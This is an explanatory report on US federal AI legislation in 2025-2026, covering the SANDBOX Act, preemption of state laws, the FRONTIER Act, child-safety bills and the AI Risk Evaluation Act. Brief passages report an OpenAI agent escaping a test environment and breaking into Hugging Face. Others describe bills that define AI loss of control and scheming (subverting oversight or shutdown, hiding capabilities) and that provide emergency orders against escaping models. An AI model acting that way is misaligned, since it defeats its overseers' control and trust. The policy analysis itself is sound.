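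He also thought a program without support from both parties would not last. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, ended its own sandbox under Biden in 2022 and announced its return under Trump in early 2025. A company would be reluctant to build a product around a waiver that might disappear after the next election. A statute would reduce this risk, because a new president could not repeal it alone.

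### What working sandboxes have shown

Regulatory sandboxes have existed for about a decade, mostly in finance. The table gives Nabil's figures for how many companies some of them admitted.

| Program | Companies admitted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | More than 200 | By late 2021 |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | More than 100 | By late 2021 |
| Utah legal services | 31 | First year, from August 2020 |
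| Hawaii digital currency | 16 | By November 2021 |
| Arizona financial technology | 11 | By November 2021 |

Hawaii and Arizona had two of the more successful American financial programs. At least ten states created one, and several had admitted no companies by late 2021. Market size surely explains part of the gap with London and Hong Kong, which are major financial centers. But Utah's legal program attracted more companies than Arizona's financial one in much less time, which Nabil credits to clearer eligibility rules and closer contact with the regulator. Offering to waive rules is evidently not enough by itself to attract companies.

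*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of the British program, found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering, compared with companies that had not entered, and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any. The economists thought this was partly because acceptance reassured investors and reduced uncertainty about regulation.

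That is encouraging for startups, but the regulator chose which companies to admit and may have picked ones that investors would have liked anyway. The study's comparisons only partly correct for this. Investment is also a poor measure of whether consumers benefit, because a company can attract more money either by having a better product or because investors expect it to keep an advantage over competitors that must follow the usual rules.

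In a 2020 World Bank survey of regulators, cited by the Cato Institute, 88 percent said their sandboxes had attracted innovators, and half of the agencies with sandboxes said they had revised regulations because of what they learned. The officials were judging their own programs, so their answers may be too favorable. The second figure is more persuasive because a revised regulation is a concrete result.

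Utah's AI program is a closer comparison because it lets companies test AI products under modified state rules. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, a state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions in Utah for nearly 200 common medications.

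Under this design, the company gets more freedom as it gains experience with real patients. An agreement under the SANDBOX Act could include similar stages, but the bill would not require them. The pilot is too new to show whether the AI prescribes well, and even good early results would not rule out rare dangers. A system that made a serious mistake with one patient in every thousand would have about a 60 percent chance of making none with its first 500. That uncertainty is reasonable to accept for acne creams, but a system that prescribed heart medication would need a much larger test.

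Together, these programs suggest that a sandbox can help companies raise money and help regulators improve their rules. They provide much weaker evidence for a government-wide waiver office. The British regulator knows the industry it supervises and deals with the consequences if a test goes wrong. OSTP would handle medical devices, bank loans and drones, and another agency would deal with the consequences. None of the programs in the table gives a separate political office the power to overrule the regulator.

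### The bill's record

Cruz introduced S. 2750 alone. By June 2026 it had no cosponsors and had seen no action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*. Cruz's committee had not held a markup on it. The Take It Down Act was still the only law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August.

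Apparently no one had introduced a House companion bill by December 2025, although Jay Obernolte had said he was working on one. The coalition's letter that month to the leaders of both chambers cited only the Senate bill. S. 2750 will expire when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Why it stalled

Cruz controlled the committee's agenda, so no other chair could have kept his bill from a markup. The bill must have gone without one because of his own priorities or the votes he expected.

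The bill likely failed to advance partly because it did not address the AI industry's main complaint, state laws. White noted in *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox* that the bill never mentions preemption, although preemption was central to Cruz's thinking. Even some of the endorsements were really about state laws. Alliance for the Future praised the bill for helping to avoid "a patchwork of state laws," which it would not have done. A company worried about California's rules had little reason to lobby hard for a waiver from federal ones, and Cruz and the White House soon put their own effort into preemption.

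The administration could also achieve much of what the bill proposed without Congress. It had already withdrawn some AI guidance and told agencies to plan to revoke ten regulations for every new one. When John Hickenlooper asked about a national AI law, Kratsios told him that regulators already had a "very rich history" of updating their rules for new technologies. Kratsios was arguing against a broad new law like the EU's, but his point also weakens the case for a special waiver office.

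Agencies' existing powers have limits, however. An agency usually has to go through a long public process to change a formal regulation, and it can't drop a regulation that a statute requires. If officials promise not to enforce a rule, their successors can start enforcing it. The SANDBOX Act would have given companies firmer protection, but it was less urgent while a sympathetic administration was in office.

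The Senate's 60-vote threshold worsened the bill's prospects because Cruz needed Democratic votes to reach it. Even Blunt Rochester, a Democrat who liked her own state's sandbox, doubted his design. Reconciliation was not a realistic way around the threshold because waiving rules would have little direct effect on the federal budget.

But a filibuster cannot explain why no Republican cosponsored the bill. Ted Budd of North Carolina, who chaired the hearing, called it "very helpful," and Marsha Blackburn was pleased to see Cruz propose something on AI. Neither had signed on by June 2026. Senators often cosponsor bills that have no chance of passing, because they give up almost nothing by doing so. Cruz may not have asked them, which would suggest that the bill was a low priority for him too. The state-law explanation therefore seems the most convincing, with the 60-vote threshold as a reason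 not to spend time on a markup.

Narrower versions of the idea attracted more attention from Congress. A House bill, H.R. 4801, would have created AI sandboxes only for financial firms. Americans for Financial Reform's *More than 60 Civil Rights, Consumer, Labor, Technology Organizations Oppose Legislation* (2025) reports that 64 groups opposed it in December 2025. By July 2026, the Senate's CLARITY Act, a major cryptocurrency bill, included sandboxes for financial firms called "AI Innovation Labs." In the letter *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), published by Americans for Financial Reform, 78 groups asked Senate leaders to keep the labs out of the bill. Limiting the sandbox to one sector met one of Nabil's criticisms of Cruz's bill. Attaching it to legislation that the crypto industry badly wanted also gave it a route to the Senate floor that S. 2750 never had.

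## The return of preemption, November 2025 to August 2026

House Republicans revived the freeze on state AI laws months after the Senate voted to remove it from the tax bill. In late 2025 they considered attaching it to the annual defense authorization act but backed away, even though the White House was pressing Congress for a federal framework, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, had fought the idea.

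This time the House, not Cruz's committee, initiated the effort. Preemption had a worse chance in the defense bill than in the tax bill, because the defense bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and its negotiators would normally consult Cantwell, who had cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium.

### The executive order of 11 December

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress passed a national standard. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, argues that fifty sets of rules burden startups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that laws such as Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force AI models to produce false results. The table lists the order's main instructions.

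| Official | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Secretary | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Secretary | Make states with those laws ineligible for some federal broadband money | 90 days |
| Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that change AI models' truthful outputs | 90 days |
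| Chair of the Federal Communications Commission | Start considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce Department identifies the onerous laws |
| The president's AI and science advisers | Recommend a federal statute to Congress | None |

Cruz had no formal role, because an executive order needs only the president's signature. The Office of the Federal Register's record of the event, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), lists him in its index of names, along with Thune and Lutnick.

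The order borrowed Cruz's method of using broadband money as leverage. The administration had reduced the cost of the BEAD broadband program, and the order targeted the money left over. A state with an onerous AI law would lose its "non-deployment funds," the money for purposes other than building networks. States stood to lose less than under Cruz's June 2025 text, which, as Cantwell read it, could have taken their construction money too. The order was harsher than Cruz's final version in one respect, because a state could not protect itself by turning down new money.

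Agencies also had to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

The order lists some state laws that the proposed federal statute should not preempt, including those on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* described this as a carve-out preserving state child safety laws. However, the carve-out applies only to the recommendation to Congress, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law.

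### What the order could do without Congress

A president can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law. The task force's lawyers would have to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Conflict would be hard to show for the state laws on frontier models, because no federal statute imposed safety duties on the companies that develop them.

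The broadband threat had a similar weakness. The order applies it only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," and Congress had never made BEAD money depend on a state's AI laws. A state could point out that the Senate had removed such a condition from the tax bill in July.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC published a proposed policy statement in July 2026, about four months after the deadline. In it, the agency warned that a company could break federal law by designing a chatbot to avoid discriminatory outputs, and suggested that Colorado's law might expose companies to that risk. The theory would better fit a state law that made chatbots misstate facts. Colorado's law covers decisions such as hiring, and changing how software ranks job applicants does not obviously deceive anyone. A policy statement also gives only the agency's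 reading of the law, which a court could reject.

The order's threat of lawsuits did not deter Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier safety law on 6 July 2026. A month earlier, a person familiar with the industry's thinking had told Semafor that states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption" and that companies were growing impatient. A future president could also revoke the order, as Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, so companies that wanted lasting relief from state laws needed a federal statute.

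### From a freeze to an exchange

The 2025 moratorium had offered its opponents almost nothing in return for giving up state laws. In March 2026, the White House and House Republican leaders tried instead to add preemption to a package of child-safety bills that might attract Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026). Marsha Blackburn had argued before the moratorium's defeat that Congress should pass its own protections for children before it limited the states, and the new plan would do both at once.

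On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework covering child safety, copyright, liability and preemption, and asked Congress to pass a law by the end of the year. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) describes the framework as consistent with the December order and with the AI Action Plan, which had recommended regulatory sandboxes. Blackburn released her own 291-page draft at about the same time.

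A second possible trade emerged that spring, in which Congress would override state laws on frontier models but replace them with federal safety duties. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Until then the White House had mostly dismissed national-security risks from AI and focused on blocking state safety laws. On 2 June Trump signed an order to set up voluntary federal testing of frontier models before release.

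AI companies changed their position too. At Cruz's May 2025 hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had opposed compulsory vetting of models. By June 2026, the company was recommending mandatory federal review. It called its approach "reverse federalism," meaning that Congress should build on existing state measures, including a relatively strong one in Illinois.

The companies had practical reasons to change. If they already had to comply with frontier laws in several large states, a federal law modeled on those laws would add little to their costs and could prevent stricter laws.

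### The 2026 proposals compared

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would put in their place | Status and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | AI laws that conflict with a light national standard | National policy on child safety, copyright and liability | A blueprint for Congress to turn into law |
| Blackburn's draft, March | Some AI laws, with room for states to go further on child safety | The Kids Online Safety Act, rules on children's use of chatbots, other protections | Discussion draft |
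| Great American AI Act, June | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Safety plans and audits for large frontier developers | Discussion draft; the override would end after three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Laws that make developers disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks | Safety plans, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Introduced in the House; the override has no end date |

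Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models but not how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would have ended California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and "federalized" the frontier safety measures in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards that replaced those measures.

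The draft's preemption was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which also covered the use of AI. In exchange, the draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

The draft quickly met opposition from industry groups, civil society and labor. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) nevertheless called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. On 23 July the draft's sponsors introduced its section on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act.

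### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon (such as a biological or cyber weapon), carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

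The duties increase with the developer's size, which the bill measures over the previous three years.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model, including any assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year |
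| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also undergo assessment by an organization with a federal license |

The FRONTIER Act would cover some companies that the June draft would not have, because it counts spending as well as revenue. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $200 million would have fallen below the June draft's threshold, yet it would count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Counting spending makes sense because a company can build a dangerous model before earning much from it.

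The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could pass, so the assessment of very large developers matters more. It tests whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. An improbable disaster that could kill millions would therefore count heavily, whereas under the SANDBOX Act agencies would mainly consider harms that were "likely."

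The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary stop or restrict work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If tests showed that a new model was about to escape its developer's control, for example, the Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, but the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, renewable on new findings. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could face up to ten years in prison.

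In return, developers would get some protection from the federal government. No official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That could matter to companies such as Anthropic. The administration had placed export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then lifted the controls around the start of July. If the administration used export controls again because of imminent catastrophic risk, a developer could challenge them in court.

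The override of state law is narrower in subject than the one in the June draft. States could not impose new requirements that developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of that risk management, or report safety incidents. They could still protect minors, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and set rules for their own agencies. The word "new" leaves the effect on existing laws unclear. The sponsors wanted a uniform national standard, so they probably meant to override California's law too, but a court might read "new" as exempting it.

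The override also protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whereas the federal duties apply only above the computing threshold. A company that used a tenth of that computing power to build a specialized model for designing viruses would not have to give the federal government a safety plan, and no state could require one. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, which is a serious flaw because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

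The FRONTIER Act leaves the minimum requirements for safety plans to Commerce Department regulations. The SANDBOX Act could have weakened it further by letting the White House waive those regulations.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors presented it as urgent in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, admitted that the bill was imperfect but said he wanted one that could pass in this Congress. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER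 Act* (2026).

### Why safety groups rejected the exchange

Some of the strongest opposition came from people who wanted federal rules for frontier models. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" in his response to the June draft. He argued that it would turn the minimum protection states now provide into a maximum that no state could exceed.

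Carson's argument is persuasive because AI changes quickly and Congress rarely legislates on it. If a new danger appeared in 2028, a state legislature could respond within months, while Congress might take years. The June draft partly addressed this by ending the override after three years, which would also have given companies a reason to return to Congress and negotiate. The FRONTIER Act blocks fewer state laws but does so indefinitely, so Carson's objection is stronger for the laws the act covers.

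Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk. But he thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," and said state laws already did far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. That argument worked better against the 2025 moratorium, because the June draft left states free to regulate the use of AI and the FRONTIER Act expressly protects their laws on harm to minors. On catastrophic risk, the emergency orders go well beyond the publishing and reporting requirements that make up most of California's law.

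Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI considered the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but he thought its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. He wanted Congress to fix the draft and pass it. The July bill narrowed the preemption, which brought it closer to his position.

Preemption might also prevent Congress from passing safety rules that both parties would otherwise accept. A staff member of the Alliance for Secure AI argued this in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), complaining that Washington was using up its political capital on a debate about federalism. But preemption was what many companies and Republicans hoped to gain from a bill. Without it, sponsors would have needed another way to win their support, though the summer's security incidents may have provided one.

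Many Democrats had a simpler reason to refuse: they expected more power after the November election. When Semafor asked Cantwell in early June whether Congress could pass something in 2026, she answered, "It's June." Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said states would have to act until Congress could.

### Why Republicans disagreed about the package

Blackburn and the White House were meanwhile negotiating the child-safety exchange. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House would support three measures in return for overriding some state AI laws:

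- the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to protect minors
- the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI imitations of real people
- age verification requirements

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* that the package would also include the App Store Accountability Act. Blackburn's spokesperson said it would not be "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety."

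Her involvement was important but made the talks awkward, because in 2025 she had abandoned Cruz's five-year compromise a day after agreeing to it. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that the episode had seriously chilled relations between her and Cruz, and between House and Senate Republicans. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, so she might soon lead a state whose powers the package would limit.

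House and Senate Republicans also disagreed about KOSA itself. The Senate's version would give platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. The House passed its own child-safety package in June without that duty, relying more on parental controls. The Senate had approved KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, but House Republican leaders let it die.

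They also disagreed about state authority. Thune warned that many senators were worried about "not trampling state's rights." Houchin told The Daily Signal that federal child-safety rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" because states can respond to parents faster. She also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, so she accepted a single national standard for catastrophic risk but not for child safety.

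Copyright and artists' rights divided the party less openly, but they made a deal harder to reach. Blackburn wanted national protection for creators, so any senator who disliked the NO FAKES Act had a reason to oppose the whole package, including the parts on children.

For this reason, some supporters of preemption opposed the exchange. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that regarded the moratorium's defeat as a mistake, warned in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) that combining the subjects "could sabotage" the debate on each. The James Madison Institute, which had praised the SANDBOX Act, also objected. Its analyst Turner Loesel argued that preemption would be a "Pyrrhic victory" if Congress accepted limits on online speech to get it, and he urged the administration to walk away.

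The concern about speech is reasonable. A platform that faced liability for harm to minors might remove lawful posts about drugs or suicide to be safe, including some that help teenagers. Supporters could reply that KOSA mainly regulates platform design, through protective default settings for minors and limits on features that encourage endless scrolling.

Semafor reported that Hawley and other populist Republicans objected instead to giving AI companies anything that looked like a victory. By 24 June the plan faced resistance from lawmakers, advocates and even administration officials, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Senate Judiciary Committee leaders were also trying to put their own online-safety measures into the next defense bill, which would have given senators another way to pass child-safety rules without accepting preemption.

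### The July meeting and Cruz's markup

In May, Cruz had promised parents at the Capitol that he would move KOSA through the Commerce Committee as one of four child-safety bills, but he gave no date, according to The Washington Times (2026). In June he told Politico that the markup was for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law," and that he would choose the bills after seeing where the parties could agree. Duball (2026) reported in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that Cruz hoped to hold the markup on 29 July. Cruz had called for federal AI standards since September 2025, but his plans for the markup did not commit him to a vote on a framework bill of his own.

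Trump met Cruz and Blackburn at the White House on 20 July but did not give Blackburn's package a final endorsement. Anonymous sources told Politico that Cruz doubted the package could pass the Senate, although Punchbowl News later reported that he would support it. The House and Senate had only 33 shared working days scheduled for the rest of the year.

The next day, Cruz said publicly that if Blackburn introduced her bill with narrow preemption language, "it's my intention to mark it up," and that he would expect to support it. NAMIC (2026), a trade association for insurers, called this a change from his earlier stance. Blackburn still had to produce a text that the White House would accept.

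Child-safety groups were pressing Cruz to keep KOSA as it was. ParentsSOS, a group of parents whose children had died after online harm, asked him and Cantwell to preserve the bill's duty of care and its protections for state law. A broad override of state law would have put those protections at risk.

On 5 August the committee approved KOSA by voice vote, along with bills on chatbots and AI toys. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026), Cruz described the five bills on the agenda and mentioned no general override of state AI laws. The child-safety half of the exchange had advanced without preemption. Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026) reports that Blackburn told the committee KOSA would become law. The bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House, so she might yet have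 needed the White House's help, but she now had less reason to agree to preemption in return.

Frontier models were also missing from the agenda. *It's the Final Countdown*, in the newsletter Franklin Square Tech Weekly, reported that Cruz had confirmed that a separate markup of a bipartisan frontier framework would be delayed until after the August recess. Senators were still negotiating over mandatory testing and government oversight. Cruz later said he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Amy Klobuchar and Thune, according to Semafor.

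## Which AI bills moved and which stalled, committee by committee

At its August 2026 markup, the Commerce Committee approved child-safety bills and took up nothing on frontier models. This suggests that AI bills moved when they suited their committee's chair. Bills that went to other chairs did somewhat better in committee than those that went to Cruz, but most then stopped on the Senate floor or in the House.

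The table compares thirteen Senate bills. Each bill's stage comes from Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, and from bill texts, committee announcements and news reports. "Referred" means the bill reached its committee and went no further.

| Bill | Lead sponsor | Subject | Committee | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (S. 146) | Cruz | Intimate images published without consent | Commerce | Law, May 2025 |
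| NPCLN Act | Budd | A network of automated laboratories using AI | Commerce | Committee approval, February 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Cruz | Parents' control over children's use of chatbots | Commerce | Committee approval, August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | Markey | Advertising and data collection in minors' chatbots | Commerce | Committee approval, August 2026 |
| Children's AI Toy Safety Act (S. 5171) | Duckworth | Injuries from AI toys | Commerce | Committee approval, August 2026 |
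| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Young | Voluntary AI standards and testing | Commerce | Referred, February 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley | Compulsory federal testing program for frontier models | Commerce | Referred, September 2025 |
| SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) | Cruz | Waivers of federal rules | Commerce | Referred, September 2025 |
| Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act | Cruz | A commission on the ethics of technology | Commerce | Referred, July 2026 |
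| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Hawley | Minors' access to AI companions | Judiciary | Committee approval, April 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) | Coons | AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness | Judiciary | Committee approval, June 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) | Durbin | Lawsuits over sexual deepfakes | Judiciary | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |
| GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) | Banks | Priority for American buyers of AI chips | Banking | Referred, though the Senate passed a version in the 2025 defense bill |

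### The one bill that became law

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar's Take It Down Act gives online platforms 48 hours after receiving notice to remove intimate images published without consent. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Melania Trump, the first lady, had campaigned for it.

Cruz's chairmanship probably did not make the difference. The Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024, when he was still in the minority, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended. In 2025 the bill had more time in the House and the support of the White House.

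The DEFIANCE Act, sponsored by Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin, addresses a similar harm. It would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue people who knowingly make or distribute them, so it went to the Judiciary Committee. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not by August. Both bills passed the Senate after going to different committees, and the House determined which became law.

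### What else the Commerce Committee approved

In February 2026 the committee approved a bill by Ted Budd and John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, to create a network of automated laboratories that use AI. In March, Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* reported that the bill was heading to the Senate floor. Cruz, who favored light regulation, had little reason to object because the bill dealt with research rather than the conduct of AI companies.

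The committee approved three AI bills on 5 August, two of which would regulate companies. Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require family accounts that let parents oversee their children's use of chatbots, and would require parental consent before a teenager could open an account. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. A bill by Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can retain information about them. The third bill, by Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, would order a study of AI toys and a plan for regulating them.

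Cruz was therefore willing to regulate AI companies when the harm was familiar and the victims were children. This fits his stated preference in 2024 for narrow laws against harms that had already happened.

The committee approved Markey's bill but removed its private right of action, which would have let individuals sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, still supported the bill.

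At the same meeting, the committee voted 15 to 13 along party lines for the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography websites to keep minors out. But too few members were in the room, so under Senate rules the committee would have to vote again, according to the committee. Cruz therefore could not send the bill to the floor that day.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act returns

Todd Young reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026 with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, according to U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Like the 2024 version, the bill would put the government's AI testing center into law and have the center promote voluntary standards. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) adds that the bill would create testing facilities with the national laboratories, fund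 research prizes, widen public access to federal data, and form a coalition with allied countries on AI standards.

The sponsors adapted the bill to a Republican government. Young replaced Cantwell as lead sponsor, and Senator Young's office (2026) said the new version reflected the Commerce Department's rebranding of the center and the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan.

The committee did not take up the bill at its August markup. Policy Soup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed it at the committee stage in July, and PolicyRisk showed three cosponsors and no roll-call votes in September. The same committee had approved the earlier version by voice vote in July 2024, when Cantwell was chair.

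Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act on 28 April with three cosponsors from both parties, according to U.S. Congress' *S. 4407* (2026), and his committee approved it 99 days later. Young's bill also had three cosponsors from both parties and had been pending two months longer. The chair's priorities can explain the difference, unlike the number of cosponsors.

Cruz may have had other reasons to wait. The administration was already running the testing center, so a law to protect it was less urgent than in late 2024, when a new president was about to take office. Cruz was also negotiating a broader frontier bill that summer and may have wanted to address testing in that bill.

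The bill's sponsors could in theory have forced a meeting, which under Senate rules requires a majority of the committee. The 13 Democrats, together with Young and Blackburn, made up 15 of its 28 members. But Young and Blackburn would have had to defy their chair, and Blackburn needed his help with KOSA, her child-safety bill.

### Cruz's ethics commission

Cruz and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced the Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act in July 2026. It would create a commission of 17 experts in fields such as philosophy, religion, medicine and technology to advise Congress on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. The president, congressional leaders and committees would appoint the members. The commission would hold public hearings and publish reports. It would have a budget of $2 million a year for five years and would close in 2032.

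The bill would make the fifth pillar of Cruz's framework, on human value and dignity, somewhat more concrete. In States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026), Vardit Ravitsky, who leads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, supported the bill but wanted the commission to include AI developers. Julian Jonker of the University of Pennsylvania warned that the appointments could still make it fairly partisan. He also thought its focus on bioethics left out job losses and deepfakes, which worry many Americans more.

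The bill went to Cruz's committee about two weeks before the August markup. It was not on the agenda, but two weeks is too short to call it stalled.

### What the AI Risk Evaluation Act would require

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, describes the bill's aims as tracking the dangers of AI to national security, civil liberties and workers.

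Participation would be compulsory. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would have to give the department whatever it requested to carry out the program, which could include:

- the model's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights, the numerical values that the model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy
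- the interface or other software through which the model runs
- details of its design and training

A company that did not comply could not sell access to its model or publish it for anyone to download. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no maximum and makes no exception for small companies.

The department would have 90 days to set up the program. It would run classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to defeat a model's safeguards, and arrange outside assessments where feasible. Each developer would get a report on the risks the testers found.

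The tests would measure the likelihood of several kinds of "adverse AI incident." One is loss of control, which the bill defines to include a system that subverts oversight or shutdown, changes its own safety limits without permission, or pursues goals its designers did not intend. Another is "scheming," which covers systems that deceive their designers or operators, for example by hiding what they can do.

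The loss-of-control definition is too broad to be useful as written. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," so a chatbot that answered in English after a user asked for French would qualify. The definition only determines what the program measures, so no company would be fined for such a mistake. But testers would have to separate trivial errors from dangerous ones for their figures to be useful.

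The bill also sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A developer that had joined the program and supplied everything the department requested could release a model even if the tests showed it might escape human control. The department could recommend safeguards but not require them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, and expected it to become active regulation.

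That expectation is reasonable, because the program would mainly produce a plan for permanent regulation. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress recommendations on standards, licenses and monitoring of AI hardware, and on whether to create a new agency. The department would also have to develop options for handling artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

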